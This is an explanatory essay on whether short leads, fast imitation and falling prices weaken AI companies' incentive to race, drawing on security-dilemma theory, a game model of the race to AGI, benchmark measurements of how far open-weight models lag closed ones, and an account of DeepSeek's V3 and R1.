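# Fast-following, distillation and falling prices: do short leads weaken the incentive to race in AI?

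## What is a first-mover advantage, and why does arms-race reasoning depend on it?

A handful of companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. When one reaches a new capability, others usually match it within months, and the price of that capability then falls steeply. Many observers still describe the competition as an arms race, in which each company hurries, and takes less care over safety than it would like, because it fears what will happen if a rival gets there first. This reasoning comes from the study of war, where striking first can decide the outcome. Whether it applies to an industry of quick imitators depends on whether there is a first-mover advantage, meaning a gain from arriving first that later arrivals cannot fully match.

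### Models, prices and followers

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and other data to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers (billions or more) that determine its output. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so it soon becomes an ordinary one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build models at or near the frontier in the United States, as do DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China.

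Most leading American developers keep their best models' parameters secret and sell access over the internet. Other developers, including DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Any company with suitable computers can then sell access to these models, and the developer cannot withdraw copies already downloaded.

Sellers price AI use by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word, and usually quote a price per million tokens. The price of the newest model can hold steady or rise while the price of a given level of performance falls sharply.

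A developer's lead is the time between when it reaches a capability and when another developer matches it, which is also the other developer's lag. A fast follower matches the leader soon after, usually at lower cost. Some followers get help from the leader's product through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A dependent follower relies on what the leader releases and slows if the leader slows. An independent rival would reach the capability on its own schedule whatever the leader did.

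### The fear of moving second

Political scientists call the problem behind arms races the security dilemma. The steps one party takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they may respond in kind even if no one wants conquest. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrated this with the British navy. Britain needed ships to keep its sea lanes open, but a fleet large enough to do that also threatened every country with a coast or sea trade.

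Much of Jervis's discussion of how to escape the security dilemma concerns how badly a state fares if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see, but one that a single surprise could destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign. His example was the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how much a Soviet lead would matter. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive one. Advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

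The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how fear alone can produce an attack. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), he asked whether two rational players could fall victim to their expectations of each other. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot first in self-defence because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or thinks the other expects him to shoot.

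Schelling then assigned payoffs to the problem. Each side gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A side that attacks alone gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. He supposed that, even when restraint is the sensible choice, there is some probability *P* that the other side will attack anyway, through irrationality, accident or a hidden preference for attack. Waiting is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, and attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, so waiting is better only while *P* is below 1 − *h*.

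If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace (*h* = 0.5), it is rational for each side to hold back as long as the chance that the other will attack is at most 50 percent. If it is worth a tenth as much, that limit rises to 90 percent. If a surprise attack is worth more than peace, attacking is rational even when the other side is certain to hold back.

Schelling expected mutual fear of attack ("he thinks we think he'll attack") to compound, but found that it does not between calculating players. If either side is likely enough to attack irrationally, the other will strike first, and the unreliable side, knowing this, will strike too. Otherwise, neither attacks. Fear does compound if people act from nervousness, because each side's fright makes it more likely to shoot, which frightens the other further.

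### What a preemptive incentive needs

Preemption means acting early because waiting would let a rival act first. It makes sense only if the prize for being first is large, the lead would last, a rival is close enough to take it, and there is no way to be sure that the rival will wait. If any of these conditions fails, the pressure to act early drops.

The size of the prize enters Schelling's arithmetic directly, as *h*. If arriving first gains little, even a deeply suspicious party can afford patience.

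In the military case, it is easy to overlook that a first mover's advantage has to last, because a successful first strike destroys the victim's means of reply. Jervis described how, before the First World War, both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an insurmountable advantage. Neither would have had that reason to move first if the other could have reversed the lead within a month. A company that releases a better AI model first, by contrast, leaves its rivals' computers, staff and money intact, and often gives them something to learn from.

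Arms-race reasoning also depends on the rival being close. Opponents of the crash programme for the hydrogen bomb could recommend waiting because they believed the United States had time to respond. Similarly, a company two years ahead of everyone else can use some of that time for testing and still be ahead.

Preemption differs from simple greed because it depends on uncertainty about whether the rival will wait. Jervis pointed out that inspection can relieve the security dilemma when each side is willing to cooperate if the other does. Reassurance does less when the prize is so large that a party would strike even if it were certain its rival would wait. In that case, only an enforceable agreement will restrain both sides.

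The incentive to rush depends more on whether rivals believe in a first-mover advantage than on whether one exists. The attackers of 1914 had reason to hurry because they thought the advantage lay with the attacker, although trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that fear that a rival is close to a disarming AI capability could motivate an attack even if the capability is a technical fantasy. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that fierce rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security.

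### Where a first mover's gains come from

*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) reviewed the evidence on pioneering firms and sorted their advantages into three kinds. A pioneer may gain technological leadership, either because its costs fall with experience or because it wins a patent race. It may also buy up scarce assets before anyone else wants them. Finally, its customers may find it costly to switch to a later brand.

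They also listed the advantages of entering late. Latecomers free-ride on the pioneer's investment and enter after the pioneer has learned which technology works and what customers want. A shift in technology can give newcomers another way into the market, and the established firm may be too set in its habits to respond.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied this to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A leader might keep its methods secret, lock in its users, or get early access to hardware, data and research talent if those become scarce. They noted that first-mover advantages are greater when late movers cannot catch up quickly. They also allowed that the advantage in AI might be weak or absent, which would make speed less valuable and give companies less reason to compete by skimping on safety. Their paper analyzes the more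 pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

The record outside AI gives that caveat some weight. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* collects what later researchers found:

- Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis reported in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed. Researchers had then overlooked them and counted successful followers as pioneers.
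- William Boulding and Markus Christen concluded in 2003 that being first lowers profits over the long term, on average and across industries.
- Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla found, using models, that pioneers did best where the market evolved slowly and saw no important technological advances. A 2016 study of European mobile operators agreed with them: the pioneers of the second generation of networks lost their lead in market share and profit when the third arrived.

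AI changes quickly, so research on the pace of technology suggests that its pioneers should keep relatively little of their advantage. This evidence should not be given too much weight, though. Lieberman himself told UCLA Anderson Review that first-mover advantage is very hard to study rigorously, partly because researchers cannot agree on who counts as first or how long to wait before measuring. The comparison may also be unfair, because people who reason in terms of an arms race usually have a much larger prize in mind than a share of the mobile phone market.

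### A game of the race to AGI

That prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military-relevant tasks. The paper, published by the American research organisation RAND, models the race as a simple game between two countries whose companies follow the national strategy. The arithmetic would be the same for two companies with the same payoffs.

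Two players choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI. That first mover receives *A*, and the other receives *B*, its benefit from adopting the technology once it exists. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower player's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers harms such as misuse, loss of control over the system and war between great powers.

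Against a rival who holds back, accelerating adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a player's expected payoff and subtracts *c*. When the gain is larger than *c*, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both players accelerate and end up worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger, the players are in a coordination game, where mutual acceleration is stable, and so is mutual restraint as long as each player expects it of the other.

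Some invented numbers show how much depends on the value of coming second. Let *A* be 100, *x* be 0.25 and *c* be 10, and change only *B*. One player's expected payoffs are then:

| What the two players do | Second place worth 20 | Second place worth 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 90 |
| This player accelerates alone | 70 | 85 |
| This player holds back alone | 30 | 75 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 80 |

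If second place is worth 20, a player facing a patient rival gets 70 by accelerating and 60 by waiting, so restraint breaks down. Raising the value of second place to 80 makes waiting the better choice (90, compared with 85 for accelerating), even though the danger, the odds and the winner's prize are unchanged. Fast imitation would raise the value of second place, because a follower that catches up in a few months collects much of what the leader collects.

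But it would not remove the pressure altogether. If the rival has accelerated, both players will incur *c* either way, and accelerating still beats holding back by 80 to 75. That remains true as long as first place is worth more than second. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second-mover advantage would change the game. If *B* exceeds *A*, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. Their conclusion that both sides will accelerate therefore depends on an assumed benefit of arriving first, which they do not set out to measure.

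They also tried a version with many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that AGI does not arrive, and the players then collect ordinary returns from whatever progress they have made. The higher *p* is, the more these interim returns matter relative to the final prize. If each player commits to one pace for good, mutual restraint lasts only if the interim return from holding back together exceeds what a player earns by accelerating alone. If players can instead respond to any breach by accelerating forever, restraint can last under weaker conditions, provided each can detect the other's cheating.

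If AGI is far off, companies have less urgent reason to try to reach it first. But a company that accelerates alone may still win customers this quarter, and that could be reason enough to accelerate.

### One sprint, or a race without a finish

Even in the version with many rounds, the game ends when someone reaches AGI. Askell and colleagues observed that much of the discussion of AI races assumes a definite endpoint like this, and that the case for such an endpoint was speculative. AI development might instead be what economists call a perpetual research race, in which companies try to stay ahead of each other and there is no endpoint. Askell and colleagues thought companies would still have an incentive to hurry, especially if the gap between them was small.

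A preemptive sprint tempts a company to take one large risk because it expects the winner to stay ahead. In the RAND game, both players bear that risk once, when AGI arrives. In continual racing, companies instead keep going at maximum speed with no finish line, and each lead is soon lost and must be won again. This creates a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet, and even a low hazard adds up if the racing never stops.

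A first-mover advantage requires a lead that lasts, and fast imitation makes leads harder to keep. If rivals match every advance within months, winning a preemptive sprint is worth much less. But a lead of a few months might still be just long enough to be worth fighting over repeatedly. Which effect is stronger depends on how long leads in AI have lasted and how much the leader earns before rivals catch up.

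## How long does a lead in AI last?

Companies that build the best closed models, whose parameters they keep secret, can lose a lead over each other within weeks. Open-weight models take longer to catch up. Estimates of their lag range from about three months to about eight, and much of that range comes from differences in how researchers measure it.

### Counting the months

Researchers measure a lag by giving the follower and past leaders the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as competition mathematics or repairs to real software. They find the first leading model to reach the follower's score and count the months between the two releases. Because one benchmark covers only a narrow skill, researchers usually combine several into a single scale.

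Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, scores models on a scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a score of about 126, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a score of 150.

For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. That is above GPT-5 but below Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 had therefore roughly matched the frontier as it stood just before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so it was 153 days, or about five months, behind when it was released.

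The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops suddenly. An average over several months is therefore more informative than the figure for any single day.

This way of counting gives the age of the closed model that today's best open-weight model can match. Nobody can know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead until a rival matches it. The two periods can differ a good deal if the leader has just made an unusually large jump.

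### Open-weight models against closed ones

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. An open-weight model took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but the gap closed completely in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time. The gap reopened that September when OpenAI released o1-mini.

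Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 index points, which it described as slightly larger than before. The extra month is weak evidence that leads are lengthening, because four months falls inside the earlier confidence interval and the method also changed. In 2025 Epoch AI measured how much later open-weight models reached each of a range of scores. In 2026 it went through the period day by day, much as in the Kimi K2.6 example.

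The two figures for 2026 seem inconsistent at first. The best score on the index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so an 8-point gap should represent a little over six months of progress, but the lag Epoch AI reports is only four months.

The difference comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. Every score on the index is an estimate, so Epoch AI recalculates the whole index many times, each time from a random resample of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. An open-weight model can therefore score somewhat below a leader and still count as level with it, so Epoch AI matches it to a more recent leader and the measured lag is shorter. If the open-weight model's own score has to be higher, the average lag rises to six months, which is about what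 a gap of 8 points would imply at 15 points a year.

Six months seems a better guide than four to when a follower has caught up. The four-month figure, which most people quote, counts a model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in one recalculation out of twenty, but that shows only that it might have caught up. Four months is still useful as a lower bound.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to measure catching up on a single continuous scale, because developers train towards each benchmark until it no longer separates good models from bad ones. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, and "agents" that carry out long jobs with software tools. For each era, they chose benchmarks that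 people cared about at the time and measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era.

In the reasoning era, the lead lasted 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era and call the trend remarkably consistent. That reading is generous, because only the 4.8-month figure is close to half of 8.5. Three eras also make a very short series, especially when the analysts choose where each one starts.

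The other claim, that the gap moves in cycles, has better support. A company finds something new and jumps ahead, others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump. Epoch AI's index followed this pattern in 2024, when the gap closed over the summer and opened again with OpenAI's first reasoning models.

The most recent figures come from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, whose *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. As of 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The best open-weight model determines the group's lag, so 93 days is the figure to compare with Epoch AI's averages. It is close to them, though it describes a single model.

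### Hacking ability

Governments have paid particular attention to the gap in hacking skills between open-weight and closed models, because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested these skills since 2023. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models in mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

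The lower end of the 2026 range comes from 70 short tasks. The easiest are meant for a technically minded novice and the hardest for someone with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on its hacking tests, scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, but it used different tests, so the two figures do not establish that the gap has widened. AISI also cautioned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps in hacking ability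 made in April 2026 by two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were among the largest it had ever recorded. Barry's figure puts GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of around April 2026 or earlier, so it does not settle whether open-weight models have repeated those jumps.

A similar lag appears outside hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, also includes a test in which models reason about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Scores rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

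### The gap among the leading companies

Leading AI companies lose the lead to each other much faster than to open-weight models. On Epoch AI's index, the top score passed between Google and OpenAI four times between November 2025 and March 2026.

Gemini 3 Pro put Google ahead on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it 23 days later. OpenAI held the lead for ten weeks, until Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI retook the lead with GPT-5.4 Pro. Companies outside the top two or three were also close behind. Meta's Muse Spark, a closed model released in April 2026, scored about as high as the best models had two months earlier.

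Many of these changes are too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, but the uncertainty range that Epoch AI gives for each score is about ten points wide. A different choice of benchmarks could easily have reversed their order. It is more accurate to describe two or three companies as sharing the front, with the nominal lead going to whichever most recently released a model.

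Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the agent era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era and every 213 before that. A lead among these companies seems to last roughly until a competitor releases its next model.

This kind of catching up probably involves little copying of the model that has just taken the lead. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, with scores of 155.3 and 155.9. Neither company could have copied a model released the same day. They may have learned from each other's earlier products, but judging by dates like these, they look more like independent rivals than a leader and a follower that depends on it. Release dates alone can't rule out copying by open-weight developers, whose models arrive months later, after they have had time to study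 the leader's.

### Tests that a developer can prepare for

An estimate of the lag in months is only as reliable as the benchmarks it is based on. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, for example by building practice tasks that closely resemble the real ones, and the questions may also end up in the training data. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder to the public ones. It says its estimate may therefore understate the true gap.

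Estimates of the lead depend on which benchmarks are used. The clearest example is the April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as closed American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which includes tests that are not public, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak.

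CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty at the same time. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability *σ*(*θ* − *δ*), where *σ* is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when ability and difficulty are the same. CAISI then converted ability into a scale on which 400 more points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

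GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260 on this scale, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving any given task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

The individual results show where that difference comes from:

| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
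|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | Public | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Semi-private | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 78% | 44% |
| Difficult hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Public | 71% | 32% |

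The table does not quite show that DeepSeek trained on the public tests, because the hacking challenges are public too and DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on them (though its score there is an estimate from a subset of the tasks). It came close to the best models in mathematics and science partly because those tests have become too easy. When the best model scores 96 or 100 percent, a weaker one can score nearly as well without being close in ability. A developer that reports mostly easy or familiar tests will therefore appear to have caught up, whether or not it has tuned its model to them.

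CAISI found the same pattern on a smaller scale a few months later. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Cloutier and colleagues had also matched it to GPT-5.2 using different benchmarks, which makes the six-month figure more credible. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was level with a closed model from four months earlier, as AISI's short tasks had also suggested. Z.ai had placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have practised on, it scored 42 percent, against 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for GPT-5.5.

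Even an independent composite benchmark score can mislead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues selected, but they write that they still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, and largely to benchmarks being an imperfect proxy for real work.

Some errors instead make the followers look further behind than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that it had not yet scored some of the newest open-weight models, which made the gap look larger than it was then.

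### Long tasks and reliability

Followers seem to catch up on short, self-contained problems sooner than on long ones. AISI's longest test, a simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older, but in the simulated attack it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. The simulated attack result is weaker evidence, according to AISI, because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

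Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July 2026. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the same attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5.

Kimi K3 did finish the attack once in ten attempts, though. If a capability counts as matched when a follower first manages it, Kimi K3 had caught up with the closed models that can complete the attack. But the best of those models finished it in six or seven attempts out of ten. One success in ten is of little use to someone who wants to hand over a long job and not check on it, and by that standard Kimi K3 was still behind.

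An average score can hide the same difference. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, mostly by completing the earlier stages. It never reached the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target machine. The most capable models reached it in an average of 20 tasks.

### When the clock starts

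All of these lags run from one public release to another. Companies finish training a model some time before they release it, and can use it themselves in the meantime. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate that Anthropic held its Mythos model for about 114 days before releasing it as Fable, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

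If a leader waits 114 days to release its model and a follower releases at once, a six-month lag between public releases corresponds to a real lag of nearly ten months. The correction is smaller if the follower also waits. Cloutier and colleagues raise such delays as an objection to their own finding that followers are catching up faster, and answer that long delays are nothing new. That is a fair defence of the trend, since the delay for GPT-4 was longer than the one for Mythos, but public release dates will still understate the lag whenever the leader waits longer than the follower. Leading companies also do not always release their most capable models, which Epoch AI lists as a second reason why its estimate may be too low.

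Open-weight developers have also begun to delay releasing their weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights while it completed safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The model's lag can therefore be measured to its launch or to the release of its weights. The launch date matters more to a closed company worried about losing customers, because Z.ai can start selling access then. For anyone worried about misuse, the lag ends when the weights are available to download.

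## What did DeepSeek's releases of 2025 show about catching up?

DeepSeek, an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best-known case of a follower catching up. It released a general-purpose model called V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost far less to use, and American technology shares fell. Many people took this as proof that leads in AI are fragile. Others thought DeepSeek had done roughly what one would expect given falling costs.

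### How DeepSeek made V3 cheap

DeepSeek trained V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company claimed performance comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the time.

V3 uses a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, the "experts", and a router sends each token to the eight that score highest for it. One more expert processes every token. As a result, the model uses only 37 billion parameters, between 5 and 6 percent of the total, for any one token. Routers tend to overload a few experts and leave the rest idle. The usual remedy is a training penalty that can make the model worse, so DeepSeek mostly relies on a small adjustment to each expert's routing score, which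 it lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises when it is underused.

The design is hard to train because the experts sit on different chips and tokens have to travel between them. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip with slower connections. Epoch AI calculated that handling this traffic naively could have taken longer than the entire 55-day training run. DeepSeek avoided this by sending data while the chips were doing other calculations, and by favoring nearby experts when routing tokens. Even so, the chips ran at only about 23 percent of their theoretical peak.

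V3 also saves memory. A language model refers back to everything earlier in the text, and to do this quickly it normally stores a large block of numbers for each earlier token. V3 stores a compressed version and reconstructs what it needs. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this shrinks the store by up to 93.3 percent. The reconstruction takes extra arithmetic, but the smaller store makes the model cheaper to run for customers.

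DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the more usual 16-bit ones. Shorter numbers take up less memory and are faster to process, but they are less precise. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that training this way works for a very large model.

### How R1 learned to reason

OpenAI showed users o1's final answers but not the reasoning behind them. DeepSeek built a similar model and published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward.

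DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from a version of V3 that had not yet been trained to hold a conversation. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked mathematical answers against the known solution and ran computer code against tests. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for following the required format.

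Training then compared each answer with the other 15. If 4 of the 16 are correct, and leaving aside the format reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for changing the model too much at once. If all 16 answers are wrong, they score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The starting model therefore has to succeed occasionally, which is why V3 mattered so much to R1.

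Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that the model developed by itself. That is mostly fair, since nobody showed it how to reason, but the researchers doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200. Performance and answer length both jumped at that point, and "wait" became much more frequent at about the same time.

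R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3 and trained it on a few thousand cleaned-up examples of reasoning. It then alternated reinforcement learning with training on about 800,000 further examples.

The method needs answers that a program can check. DeepSeek acknowledged that the method is hard to apply to writing, and that the company had done little of this training on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. A follower using the method should therefore catch up fastest in subjects like mathematics.

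### What the six million dollars paid for

DeepSeek became famous for training a leading model for less than $6 million. It calculated the costs of both V3 and R1 by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
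| V3, final training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 are credible. Epoch AI found the figure, if anything, high for a model of this design, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million. DeepSeek's dollar figure is less well supported. The same formulas give a cost of $2.9 million, about half of what DeepSeek reported, mostly because they assume a lower price for chip time.

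DeepSeek said its V3 figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Neither figure includes salaries, and R1's excludes preparatory runs on a smaller model. A rental price is also a poor guide to what DeepSeek spent on chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation, worth about $1 billion, though he could not confirm the reports. If they are right, training V3 used about 4 percent of DeepSeek's chips for two months.

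DeepSeek's $6 million figure for V3 covers a single training run, so it is not comparable with the billions in American companies' total budgets. A better comparison is the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei put at "a few $10M's". For a company that came after DeepSeek, though, $6 million may be closer to the cost of catching up. DeepSeek had published the results of its experiments, so a later company with equally good engineers could skip many of them.

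### R1 against o1

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so its lead lasted about four months. DeepSeek compared R1 with a version of o1 that was about five weeks old.

| | o1 (December 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Programming contests (LiveCodeBench) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
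| Code editing in several languages (Aider) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 47.0% | 30.1% |
| Price per million input tokens | $15.00 | $0.55 |
| Price per million output tokens | $60.00 | $2.19 |

DeepSeek reported results for R1 and o1 on 11 measures, and Epoch AI counted six wins for o1. Two of those six score the same programming contests in different ways, so the two models won about equally often. But o1's largest leads were bigger, at 8 points on code editing and 17 on factual questions, while R1 never led by more than 2.5. R1 had matched o1 at reasoning but was weaker on factual knowledge.

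DeepSeek ran these tests itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it could not easily use o1 from mainland China. Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two unnamed models, provides an outside check. Four days after R1's release, it tied for first place there with o1 and a Google model, after adjusting for style.

The price gap between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 was much larger than any difference in quality. VentureBeat listed o1 at about 27 times the price of R1 for both input and output tokens. Epoch AI attributed most of this gap to profit margins, since it thought OpenAI was charging far more than its costs and DeepSeek little more than its own. The gap is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek's technology was more efficient, but good evidence that a rival with a similar model can threaten a leader's margins.

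### The fall in Nvidia's shares

In the last week of January, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store and, as NBC DFW reported, unsettled American markets. Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies train on, lost about 17 percent of its value in a day. A fall that large suggests many investors thought AI companies would need far fewer chips.

Amodei called the fall baffling. He argued that companies spend the savings from more efficient training on better models, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. On that view, cheaper training would not reduce the demand for chips.

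The timing also suggests that investors were reacting to more than costs. DeepSeek had published its $5.6 million figure with V3 a month earlier, and Amodei thought V3 was the more important innovation. He suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it was the first model to let users read its reasoning.

### A leap, or the expected price cut?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that US limits on the sale of advanced chips to China might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use limited hardware more efficiently. If so, even denying a follower equipment would not protect a leader's position.

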